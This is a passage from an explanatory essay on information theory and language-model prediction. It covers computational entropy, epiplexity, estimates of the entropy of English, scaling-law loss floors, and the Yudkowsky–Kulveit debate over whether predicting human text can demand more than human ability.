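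The possible error is a worst case. When Li and Teng average over all sources, the error is only proportional to η, which fits the good average scores of real models. But new mathematics and expert diagnosis are both rare and complicated, so a nearly perfect average loss guarantees little about how well a model predicts text that would take superhuman problem-solving to predict.

### Randomness that depends on the observer

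Shannon's entropy measures how uncertain a predictor with unlimited computation would be. Cryptographers use several versions of computational entropy to measure uncertainty for real eavesdroppers, who can't break a good code even though the coded message and public information may together determine the original. *Condensed Unpredictability* (2015) defines one version, HILL entropy, in which a text has k bits if no efficient test can distinguish it from something with k bits of genuine randomness, measured as min-entropy (−log₂ of the probability of the most likely outcome).

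Suppose a program stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million binary digits. The Shannon entropy of the output can't exceed 128 bits, because the seed determines every digit. But if the program is a good pseudorandom generator, the output appears to have almost a million bits of entropy to an observer who doesn't know the seed and can run only efficient algorithms. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist but have not proved it.

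The secret prime factor shows why more than one version is useful. Once we know the 617-digit number, the factor has almost no HILL entropy, because anyone can check a candidate by dividing, but it is still very hard to predict. Unpredictability entropy captures this difficulty because it requires only that efficient algorithms fail to predict the item, even if they can recognise it.

*Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) describes an earlier theorem by Vadhan and Zheng that connects computational entropy to log loss for short items, such as a single token. If a token looks k bits more random to efficient observers than it really is, then every efficient algorithm's predictions diverge from the true distribution by at least k bits, apart from a negligible amount. The converse also holds. So k is the difference in log loss between the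 best efficient predictor and the Bayes-optimal one.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, adapted this idea to machine learning. They begin with a predictive family V, the set of models that an observer is allowed to use. The V-entropy of an outcome Y is the lowest average log loss that any model in V can achieve. The predictive V-information from X to Y is the amount by which seeing X lowers that loss:

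V-information = V-entropy of Y without X − V-entropy of Y given X

If V includes every possible model, these quantities become Shannon's entropy and mutual information. If V is a smaller family, they measure what the observer can use. Suppose an observer who hasn't read Winograd's sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators can only guess which group feared violence, for a loss of 1 bit. Reading the sentence removes that loss for a person but not for the language models of around 2016, so it gives the person 1 bit of usable information and the models none.

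In Shannon's theory, processing a message can't add information about anything else. Xu and colleagues show that processing can add usable information, as when decrypting a message makes its subject far easier to predict. They also prove that V-information can be estimated reliably from samples if the family of models isn't too complex, whereas Shannon's version is notoriously hard to estimate for complicated data.

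### Epiplexity

V-entropy has a loophole because it can count a program as efficient even if nobody could ever have found that program. For example, a tiny program with the secret prime factor written into it could instantly fill in the reference book's blank. Finzi and colleagues make the related criticism that V-entropy limits the computation for running a model but not for finding it.

Their alternative also charges for the length of the program. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, choose the program P that minimizes

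length of P in bits + average log loss of P on the whole dataset

The length of the winning program is the dataset's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and the program's remaining loss is the time-bounded entropy. Writing half of the secret factor into the program would reduce the loss by about 500 bits but increase the length by about 500 bits, so it would gain nothing. The Hutter Prize counts the size of the decompressor for the same reason.

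Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer with limited time can usefully learn, and time-bounded entropy measures how much still looks random to that observer. A page of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program just assigns a probability of one half to heads on each toss.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned to predict almost perfectly. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the result was effectively random to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computation, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, and an observer with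 unlimited computation could follow any of them step by step.

Another experiment with rule 54 compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that worked through the intermediate rows. At low compute budgets, direct prediction did better, and those models had to learn increasingly elaborate shortcuts. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step models suddenly did better with a much shorter description, probably because they had learned the simple rule. Limited computation can therefore force a predictor to learn more than the process that generated the data contains, whereas a predictor with unlimited computation wouldn't need the shortcuts. Finzi and colleagues expect that in natural data, by contrast, more computation will reveal more structure at realistic budgets.

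They also found that web text had more epiplexity, or learnable structure, than equally large samples of chess games or small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random to the models. Structure was only a tiny fraction of the total information in all three, even the text, so a small share doesn't make it unimportant.

These measurements are rough. Finzi and colleagues can't search all possible programs, so they use neural networks. Their simpler method estimates epiplexity as the area between a model's falling loss curve and its final loss, and it typically gives values several times larger than their more rigorous method. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method gives developers the low-compute signal they would need to train a model for epiplexity directly. Epiplexity also counts structure of any kind. A million bits about surnames would count as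 much as a million bits about physics, so a high value isn't evidence of superhuman reasoning.

### Which standard each side assumes

Patel's argument to Sutskever, that a perfect imitator of people could be no better than people, relies on the Bayes-optimal standard, because people produce the distribution that no model can beat. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning could make it seem impossible for a model trained on human data to surpass human intelligence, but they object that it ignores computation. Matching the distribution takes no more skill than producing the text only if the predictor has unlimited computation. For example, the author of the reference book could choose two primes and multiply them, while a predictor that sees the product first has to factor it to predict the factors.

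People who say the task has no human ceiling also tend to argue from the Bayes-optimal predictor. They are right about that predictor, and one line of text about a prime factor is enough to prove it. But the example doesn't help forecast what real models will do, because no feasible amount of training would teach a model to fill in the factor. To support a claim about real systems, they need examples that an efficient predictor could learn to handle and that people can't.

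Silver's objection that language models build on human knowledge makes most sense as a claim about the ideal learner. Even with unlimited reasoning, such a learner can't recover a fact that the text doesn't determine, although it could draw many conclusions that no one has drawn before.

Forecasts based on scaling laws extrapolate a fitted loss curve, and Arora and Goyal treated the floor of that curve as the entropy of language. But if all the models used to fit the curve were too small to find some pattern, the floor would include the loss from missing it. The floor might then be closer to the time-bounded entropy, and a model could reach it even if much of the text still looked random to the model only because it couldn't compute enough to find the patterns.

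## How much of human text is unpredictable

A novelist may name a detective Harris when Porter would have worked just as well, and no predictor that sees only the preceding text, however intelligent, can know which name is coming. People who doubt the "no ceiling" argument can therefore reply that if most of the remaining loss is entropy from free choices like this one, a smarter predictor has little left to gain. This reply depends on how large the entropy is, which researchers have tried to measure since 1951, and on whether a minimum loss also limits how much skill prediction requires.

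### Guessing and betting on letters

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon first used letter frequencies to estimate how predictable English is. A predictor that knows only the 26-letter alphabet has a loss of 4.7 bits per letter. Knowing how common each letter is reduces the loss to 4.14 bits, knowing the previous letter as well reduces it to 3.56, and knowing the previous two reduces it to about 3.3. Shannon had no frequency tables for longer strings, so he used a human guesser instead.

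The subject guessed 15 characters from each of 100 passages in *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone, and could consult a dictionary and frequency tables. In a further test, the subject knew the preceding 100 letters and guessed the next one correctly on the first try 80 times in 100. In a simpler version of the game, most mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations are possible.

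Guess counts don't reveal how confident the guesser was, so they only put limits on the entropy. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess is right the other 20%. The odds might be 80 to 20 at every letter, for an entropy of 0.72 bits. Or the guesser might be certain of 60% of the letters and face an even choice between two candidates for the rest. That pattern produces exactly the same guess counts, but its entropy is only 0.40 bits. Shannon proved that patterns of these two kinds are the extremes. If qᵢ is the share of letters that an ideal guesser finds on guess number i, then

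Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ Σ qᵢ log₂(1/qᵢ)

For the test with 100 letters of context, this gave his range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character.

The upper limit holds for any guesser, but the lower one requires an ideal guesser, which people aren't. Shannon argued from rough calculations that the formula's lower limit was loose enough to more than make up for this. The samples were also small, and his upper limit rose from 2.2 to 2.8 bits when the subject saw six letters instead of five, even though extra context can't raise the true value.

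Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had people bet on the next symbol instead. Subjects divided their money among 27 symbols and received 27 times the amount they had placed on the correct one. Someone who put half the money on the correct symbol would multiply it by 13.5, while someone who spread it evenly would break even. The entropy estimate is log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits, minus the average base-2 logarithm of the factor by which each bet multiplies the money. Always betting half on the correct symbol gives 4.75 − 3.75 = 1 bit, which is the log loss for a probability of one half. The betting game therefore measures log loss directly instead of inferring it from guess counts.

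Twelve subjects each spent about five hours betting on 75 characters from the same biography. The best achieved 1.29 bits per character, and pooling all their bets gave an estimate of 1.25. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) quotes the pooled figure as the upper limit. People tend to bet too much on long shots, which makes the estimate too high.

A computer program can also play Shannon's game, and because we can read its probabilities, we can see where its uncertainty falls between the two limits. Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* did this with a crude model of letters. The result suggests that the entropy of English is probably less than six-tenths of the way up Shannon's range, which puts it below about 1.0 bits per character, or 1.1 with a smoothed version of the data. This assumes that the program's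 uncertainty is spread over letters roughly as a person's is.

### Longer contexts and other kinds of text

These experiments mostly used text from a single biography, and Shannon's gave subjects at most 100 letters of context. Shannon expected the entropy to fall further if predictions also used structure that extends over paragraphs and chapters, but also to depend more on the type of text. His subjects did somewhat worse on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry than on ordinary literary prose.

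Language models can use far longer contexts than human volunteers can, and their average loss gives an upper limit on the entropy. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) measured this loss, which they call the code length, in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. They used three models from outside developers (OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B) and trained a fourth, with 1.7 billion weights, on at least a hundred times less data. They tested all four on nine collections of text, including web pages, Wikipedia, BBC news, stories and poems.

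On web text, the models' losses were within Shannon's range at 100 characters of context and kept falling slowly out to about 10,000, with no sign of levelling off. (The fourth model could take only about 9,500 characters, half as much as the others received.) Three of the four models had almost identical losses beyond 1,000 characters, though their losses differed noticeably below 100. The loss on Wikipedia also kept falling. Poetry was harder to predict, and its loss seemed to plateau.

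More context made an increasing share of tokens almost certain and the others slightly more predictable. The two effects contributed about equally to the fall in the average, possibly because a longer context lets a model work out more precisely some factor that shaped the whole text, such as its topic. Assuming this explanation, Scheibner and colleagues infer that a predictor that knew this factor exactly would face less than half a bit of entropy per character.

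Some of the decline could come from memorized training text. But Scheibner and colleagues also looked for long-range structure without using a model. They counted how often each pair of characters appeared at a given distance and found that one character carries a tiny amount of information about another thousands of characters away. They couldn't tell whether the difference between poetry and web text came from the writing or from what the models had trained on.

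The agreement between models doesn't prove that their losses are close to the entropy either, since similar models can miss the same patterns. In the one model whose training the researchers controlled, predictions from short contexts soon stopped improving, while predictions from long contexts improved much more slowly. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* found that losses on children's stories and Wikipedia articles also began to level off first at short contexts as the training set grew. The measured losses at long contexts may therefore still be well above the entropy.

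Nobody knows where the decline ends. In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fitted a curve in which the entropy per character falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the context length. A hundred times more context would then leave a tenth of the entropy, and with enough context it would approach zero. Scheibner and colleagues find a much slower decline than the short-context data would suggest, but they can't rule out zero as the limit. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, also treats the question as open, partly because entropy estimates converge extremely slowly. A limit of zero would mean only that surprises become rarer, relative to the amount of text, as the text goes on, so it wouldn't make novelists predictable at the lengths they actually write.

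Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) tried instead to calculate the entropy from the way texts are organized. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, they had a language model divide each text into at most K coherent chunks, then divide each chunk again, and so on down towards single tokens. The result is a tree with the whole text at the top. They compared these trees with random ones, in which every way of dividing a chunk is equally likely. For example, a three-token text can be divided into two chunks in four ways if one chunk may be empty, so that division has an entropy of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. For a long text, the total entropy of all the divisions, divided by the number of tokens, depends only on K.

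For 925 Reddit stories, K = 4 matched best and gives about 2.5 nats per token. Llama 3.3 70B had a measured loss of 2.56 nats on the same stories. The best K was 2 for children's stories written by AI, 3 for those written by people, and 6 for modern poetry, and the measured losses rose in the same order.

If this account is right, much of the uncertainty in text comes from how writers organize their ideas. But the trees contain no words, so two stories could have identical trees without sharing a sentence. The entropy of the trees therefore can't be the entire entropy of the text, and the close match in the numbers could be partly a coincidence. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out word choice, grammar and knowledge of the world. They also used language models both to draw the trees and to measure the loss.

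### The constant in the scaling laws

The most widely quoted figure for the floor comes from scaling laws. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted their losses with the formula

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, a and b are positive numbers chosen to fit the results. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. With an unlimited model and unlimited data, only E would remain. Many researchers therefore read E as the entropy of text, as *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) does.

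The Chinchilla paper put E at 1.69 nats per token. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published graph. Their fit gave 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The Chinchilla team confirmed that the estimates differed mainly because their own fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it reached the best fit.

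To compare these figures with Shannon's, we convert them to bits per character. Dividing 1.69 nats by 0.693 gives 2.44 bits per token, or 0.54 bits per character at 4.5 characters per token. This is rough because token length varies. In the collections that Scheibner and colleagues used, the average ranged from 3.6 characters for some poetry to 4.8 for web text. That difference alone would move the result from 0.68 to 0.51 bits per character.

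| Source | Text | Kind of estimate | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | A biography, with 100 letters of context | Lower and upper limits | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King | The same biography | Upper limit | 1.25 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Reddit stories | Measured loss, at 3 to 4 characters per token | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Chinchilla paper, 2022 | Its mix of text | Fitted constant, at 4.5 characters per token | 0.54 |
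| Besiroglu and colleagues | The same mix | Fitted constant, at 4.5 characters per token | 0.58 |

The two fitted constants are slightly below Shannon's range, but this isn't a contradiction, because the models had much more context and different text.

A small change in the estimated floor greatly changes how much room for improvement seems to be left. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and about 1.4 trillion training tokens. With those numbers, the 2022 fit gives a loss of 1.92 nats, which is 0.23 above its floor. The corrected 2024 fit gives 1.97 nats, which is only 0.16 above its floor, so it leaves about a third less room for improvement.

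More recent work makes the constant look even less certain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting method to four published sets of training runs, including those for Llama 3. They then searched for other values of the five fitted numbers, including E, that matched the data at least as well. When extended to 300 times the largest training run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach a given loss. Some of this disagreement arose because the standard method failed to find the best fit. But in a synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

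The estimated floor also depends on the choice of formula. A popular 2020 formula by Jared Kaplan and colleagues has no constant term, so its predicted loss falls toward zero. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of that formula and Chinchilla's, and on one large set of runs it roughly halves Chinchilla's error within the range of sizes tested. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to models trained on computer code and got a substantial floor with Chinchilla's but one close to zero with the other, Farseer.

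*Scaling Laws for Code* suggests that the near-zero floor may be more accurate, because a long enough opening occurs only once and so has only one continuation. But this reasoning holds only for a fixed collection of code, not for code that hasn't been written yet.

Even a perfectly fitted E wouldn't be a measurement of the text's entropy, because it includes the loss from any pattern that none of the fitted models was on course to learn. Suppose one token in 50 is the answer to a calculation that no model in the experiment can do, and each of these tokens adds 5 bits of loss. That raises every model's average loss by 0.1 bits per token, so the fitted E includes it. If a later model learned to do the calculation, its loss would fall below E. E also includes the loss from anything a model would need a longer context to predict, and from text that looks random to efficient predictors but could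 be predicted with more computation.

E could also be too low, because it is an extrapolation. A measured loss is always an upper limit on the entropy if the model hasn't seen the text before, but an extrapolated loss can fall below the entropy. Of the figures in the table, only Shannon's 0.6 is meant as a lower limit, and it relies on his rough argument about human guessers. So there is no firm evidence for any particular amount of irreducible loss in human text, though some loss is very hard to avoid at realistic lengths.

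### Uncertainty and skill

If we knew the entropy exactly, we would know how uncertain the best predictor remains, but we still wouldn't know how hard it is to predict that well.

In an invented set of medical reports, each case history is followed by "The biopsy was" and then either "malignant" or "benign". Half the biopsies are malignant, so someone who knows only this has an average loss of 1 bit per report. An excellent doctor can use the histories to sort the patients into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance of cancer and the other with a 10% chance. If the histories contain no further information, the entropy is 0.47 bits per report, and the doctor can't get the average loss below that. Learning to reduce the loss from 1 bit to 0.47 took the doctor years of training. A fair coin has a higher minimum average loss, 1 bit per toss, but anyone can reach it immediately.

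Shannon proved in his paper that English has the same entropy per letter whether we read it forwards or backwards, then had a subject guess letters in both directions. The subject found guessing backwards much harder but did nearly as well, with 66 correct first guesses out of 101, against 70 going forwards. If two tasks with the same entropy can differ in difficulty, we can't tell from the entropy how much intelligence either one needs.

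Entropy does limit how far the average loss can fall, but a predictor near the floor may still have a lot to learn. On the 2024 fit, Chinchilla was 0.16 nats per token above the floor. Over a 500-token page, that adds up to about 113 bits, so a predictor at the floor would typically give the page a probability 2¹¹³ times higher than Chinchilla did. The average doesn't show whether those bits come from punctuation or from a few places where the next word depends on following a difficult argument.

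## Why predicting a writer can be harder than being that writer

Patel's argument about perfect imitators assumes that predicting people's words takes no more ability than writing them. Yudkowsky (2023), co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes this assumption in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet, and says this job can require more intelligence than even the smartest person who wrote any of it had.

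### The invented words and the actress

A predictor has to give a high probability to the particular words a writer chose, while the writer could have chosen any words and still produced human text.

Suppose someone asks a man to make up random words, and he says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." Coming up with "mongo" took him no effort. Now imagine a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading all his social media posts, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its loss on that word is 2.3 bits, compared with 15.6 if it had spread its probability evenly over 50,000 words. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any existing model can do this. A mind that could do it would also be very good at playing the man's character, but that wouldn't mean it was only as clever as he was.

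The argument also applies to mistakes. Training rewards a model for predicting people's errors, which is different from being prone to them. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes that person will make. She makes the same mistakes when she plays that person, but she isn't necessarily as error-prone herself.

A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger one will write 61 − 27 = 46. A predictor that has seen this answer should expect the same pupil to write 52 − 38 = 26. The pupil needs only this one method, but the predictor also needs to know the correct method and the other mistakes pupils make, and it has to work out from the first answer which method this pupil is using. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone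 Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that the machinery inside an AI that predicts human mistakes might never have been prone to them.

Yudkowsky suspects that working out exactly who is talking is much harder than being that person and saying the next word, "mongo". People can predict how a flint hand axe will chip without becoming like one, and a model needn't become like people to predict them. His other examples of text that can be harder to predict than to write include hashes and prime factors, news and scientific results, and text that people spent hours or days writing. He concludes that the training task is harder than "being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if models ended up thinking the way people do.

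The essay also claims that predicting a particular thing generally takes more intelligence than generating a realistic one. A 2026 restatement, AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, claims only that prediction is sometimes much harder. That version is easier to defend, because some text is no harder to predict than to write.

### Why inference can be harder than sampling

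Predicting a writer can be harder than being that writer, partly because the writer already knows things that the predictor has to infer. Suppose managers are writing references for former employees. Four in five want to recommend the employee, and the fifth wants to give a polite warning. They don't state their intention, but it affects their choice of words.

This manager writes "She was punctual and tidy, but". A reader starts with a 20% probability that the letter is a warning and updates it after each word by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each intention by the probability of the word given that intention, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. The numbers are invented, and the table leaves out the small words.

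| Word | Probability if recommending | Probability if warning | Reader's probability for the word | Reader's probability of a warning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| punctual | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| tidy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| but | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.94 |

The reader's probability for "punctual" is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.16. Half of that comes from managers who are giving a warning, so once the word appears, the probability of a warning rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Over the three words, the reader loses 6.3 bits. A reader who never updated would lose 8.0, and someone who knew from the start that the letter was a warning would lose 4.1. The manager did none of this arithmetic and chose words to suit an intention.

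Predicting the next word well can depend on working out where the whole text is going. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes a similar point about chess, where working out how the game might continue helps a model predict the next move.

With only two possible intentions, the reader's job is easy. But if the letter depended on 40 yes-or-no facts about the manager, the reader might have to consider about a trillion combinations, while the manager would write from just one.

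Computer scientists describe such processes with Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. A program can draw a sample in one pass through the network. It starts with the variables that nothing influences and follows the arrows, choosing each value at random with probabilities that depend on the values it has already chosen. But to compute the probability of the next word given the words so far, the program may have to add up the probabilities of every combination of hidden values that could have produced those words. Some networks allow shortcuts, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that the general problem is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximate answers are NP-hard to compute in general.

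Predicting a text can require hard inference even when the text is easy to write. Suppose a party host assigns 200 guests to three tables at random. She writes "together" or "apart" next to each pair of guests on a list, then writes out the table plan. To predict the plan from those answers, a predictor has to work out which plans fit them. There are 3²⁰⁰ possible plans, or about 10⁹⁵, and no known method can quickly find one that fits for every possible list, though many lists are easy.

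If the host writes out the table plan first, the difficulty disappears. The predictor loses log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits on each guest's table, for a total of 317, and can then look up the answer for every pair. A Bayes-optimal predictor would lose 317 bits in total on average whichever part came first. An efficient predictor that sees the pairs first may lose more, because it may fail to deduce where some guests are sitting even when the pairs already determine it.

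Tom Shlomi made this point about order in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. If a text always gave causes before effects, a predictor would never need to do better than the process that produced the text. But texts often give an outcome before the details that led to it. A model that could predict texts listing the outputs of logic circuits before their inputs well enough could solve any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Shlomi thought that even a distant successor to GPT-4 almost certainly couldn't do this, because of limits in training and model design rather than in the loss function.

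Writing exactly like the manager wouldn't make prediction easy either. A perfect double could predict by writing many letters, keeping only those that begin like the real one, and counting what comes next. The three words in the table would appear together about once in 78 letters, which is manageable. But at a loss of 2 nats per token, roughly Chinchilla's, a particular 500-token page would appear about once in 2¹⁴⁰⁰ attempts.

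Yudkowsky also contrasts language models with generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network generates samples and a second is trained to distinguish them from real examples. The first network can succeed with any sample that looks real, so it could generate its own guests and seating arrangement, along with correct answers about the pairs. Yudkowsky concludes that language models have a much harder training task.

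Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the GAN has the harder task if it has to continue a given text. In the party example, it would have to find a table plan that fitted the host's answers, since the second network could easily check it. A predictor that can't find one can spread its probability over the three tables. The contrast with GANs therefore holds only when the GAN makes up text from scratch.

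### The dispute over "being an actual human"

Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, responded in the comments the day after the essay appeared. Kulveit agreed with Yudkowsky that human ability is not an upper limit on predicting internet text, but thought it was wrong to call the task harder than being a human.

Part of the brain's work is also to reduce errors in predicting signals from the senses, which Astral Codex Ten calls a very close, though not exact, analogue of next-token prediction. Predicting those signals perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly, because almost anything in the world can affect what a person sees. Kulveit's example is a friend who worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, which required predicting the combined results of a very large number of particle collisions.

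So the comparison depends on how well each task must be done. Predicting text almost perfectly is clearly harder than predicting visual signals well enough to live an ordinary life, but Kulveit finds this comparison uninformative. At more realistic levels, there is no clear ranking. GPT-4 predicts text better than people do, but it can't do what a brain does for a person. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number that no person could remember, but that doesn't make it more intelligent than a person.

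Christiano illustrated the problem with a version of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly means breaking the encryption, which is in some sense much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But winning a third of the time isn't difficult, because a program can do that by playing at random.

Kulveit prefers to compare the inputs and limits of brains and models. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) starts from Plato's cave, where people see only the shadows of real things. It places the language model in a second cave, where it can learn about the world only by listening to the people in the first. *Bridging Predictive Minds*, another paper by Kulveit, adds that language models lack a tight feedback loop between acting in the world and perceiving the effects. A person who can't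 predict what is in a box can open it, but a model in training has to predict whatever text comes next.

Kulveit thinks that a mind able to give the invented word "mongo" a 20% probability would be far beyond superintelligence, and that imagining one doesn't help us understand real models. Any real predictor has limited resources and does best to use them where they reduce the loss most. Suppose one token in ten million is an invented word, and studying the speaker closely would save 10 bits on each. The average loss would fall by only a millionth of a bit per token. If one token in 20 is a comma, saving a hundredth of a bit on each would reduce the average loss 500 times as much.

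The same reasoning applies to errors. Kulveit compares random errors to lottery numbers, which nobody can predict. If the pupil also makes a careless slip in one sum out of 20, the predictor should assign a 5% probability to a slip in each sum, but it may be unable to tell when the next one will come. Systematic errors are predictable, but often the simplest way to predict them is to copy the process that causes them. A model might predict the answer 26 by subtracting the way the pupil does, which would make it less like a detached actress.

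Yudkowsky replied that the disputed phrase meant only that being an actual human is not enough to do the model's task. His essay was aimed at people who think that a system trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. He agreed that the model's task is not harder in principle than the tasks humans evolved to solve, if both were done perfectly. Kulveit accepted the conclusion about human text but still considered that step in the argument invalid.

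The dispute resumed in later reviews of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on the forum LessWrong. One reviewer objected that the essay makes a bold claim but defends only a modest one. A defender replied that the essay is about what happens when a predictor reaches human ability. If more ability would still make some text easier to predict, training continues to reward improvement, whether or not perfect prediction is achievable. This version of the argument is the most useful because it doesn't rely on impossibly capable minds.

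Yudkowsky and Kulveit therefore both accept that the task doesn't limit models to human-level ability, and that this doesn't determine what a particular model will learn. They disagree about whether models will think like people. Yudkowsky would be surprised if they did, while Kulveit expects that a model's limits and design could push it towards or away from human ways of thinking.

Good performance won't settle whether a model computes the way a person does. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2025) calls language models arguably the most predictive models of human cognition available. Salis and Lieto (2026) object to treating human-level performance as evidence of human-like computation. Both could be right, since a model could arrive at the pupil's 26 by the pupil's method or by a very different calculation.

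### When predicting is easier than writing

If a writer privately tosses a coin to settle a detail, even the best predictor loses 1 bit on the result, on average. The loss can be just as small for a choice that took the writer a lot of thought. A novelist might spend a month deciding whether the detective lives or dies. If the first 300 pages leave the odds at exactly even, the predictor loses 1 bit on the outcome and doesn't need to reproduce the month of thought.

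A predictor can also spread probability over several options instead of choosing one, as a writer must. A poet might try 16 rhymes before finding the right one. A predictor that assigns equal probability to all 16 incurs a loss of 4 bits, then predicts the next line without having determined which rhyme is best. A program that used those probabilities to write a poem would pick one of the 16 at random, and the poem would probably be worse than the poet's.

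Training also helps the predictor by showing it the author's actual previous words at every step, which is called teacher forcing. For example, the key idea in Euclid's proof that no finite list of primes is complete is to multiply all the primes on the list and add 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the result's prime factors must be missing from the list. Someone who would never have thought of multiplying the primes can still follow the rest of the proof after seeing that step.

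Real models have seen Euclid's proof many times, but they get the same help with an unfamiliar proof. Suppose a new proof is 300 tokens long, and a model's loss on its key line is 30 bits higher than that of an expert who saw the idea coming. If the model predicts everything else as well as the expert does, its average loss is only 0.1 bits per token higher. Yet the model might never have found the proof by itself, because the proof depends on that line.

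A hard problem can also get easier as more of the text is revealed. Once the party host begins writing out the table plan, each guest's table narrows down where the guests paired with them could be sitting. A predictor that couldn't work out the plan at the start may easily predict the last few tables. When a model generates text, it no longer has the author's words to work from, so a model that can follow proofs can't necessarily find them.

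The model may also learn how to reason from the author's words. Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it. One test is to ask a model directly how a news story will turn out, then ask it to predict a person's step-by-step reasoning about the same story. If the step-by-step reasoning gives a better forecast, the model has probably learned to copy useful steps from people, and those steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do when people take them.

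Christiano expected answering directly and copying human reasoning steps to each be better in some ways. A model has picked up unstated knowledge about news stories that people lack, which helps it answer directly, but copying human steps seemed most useful for most economically valuable work. A nearly perfect predictor would hardly need to copy those steps. Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before any model predicted that well, so how much real models rely on human reasoning would remain an empirical question.

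## Hashes, ciphertexts and factorizations

The clearest cases of text that is easier to write than to predict come from cryptography, where people design calculations to be hard to reverse. Software sites list hashes of their files, people post encrypted messages on forums, and programmers paste random-looking keys into their code. A laptop can produce any of these in a fraction of a second, but on standard assumptions, no feasible predictor can do much better than guessing.

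### Calculations that are hard to reverse

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. To test a function, we choose a random input of n bits, compute the output and give only the output to an algorithm, which succeeds if it finds any input that produces that output. In the definition that Finzi and colleagues use, the function is one-way if every efficient algorithm's chance of success shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 over any other fixed power of n as n grows. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but cryptographers have attacked several candidates for decades without success.

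A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA3-256 gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, and changing one letter of the input changes about half the bits. In November 2026, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi said he had an advance copy of a result from Anthropic, and posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could prove it later. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,”* (2026) reports that another user posted a title with the same hash less than an hour later. This didn't require reversing the function. Anyone who can guess or find out some likely titles can hash each one and compare, so a hash hides only inputs that are hard to guess.

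Encryption uses a secret key to scramble a message into a ciphertext. Someone with the key can easily recover the message, but a good ciphertext looks like random digits to everyone else.

Encrypting the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key, also gives a pseudorandom generator. Finzi and colleagues note that JAX, a machine-learning library, produces its random numbers this way. A generator is secure if its output passes every efficient test for randomness. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to being unpredictable, meaning that no efficient algorithm that has seen the string so far can guess the next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time. An efficient next-token predictor therefore can't do noticeably better than chance on a secure generator's output.

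### The cost in bits

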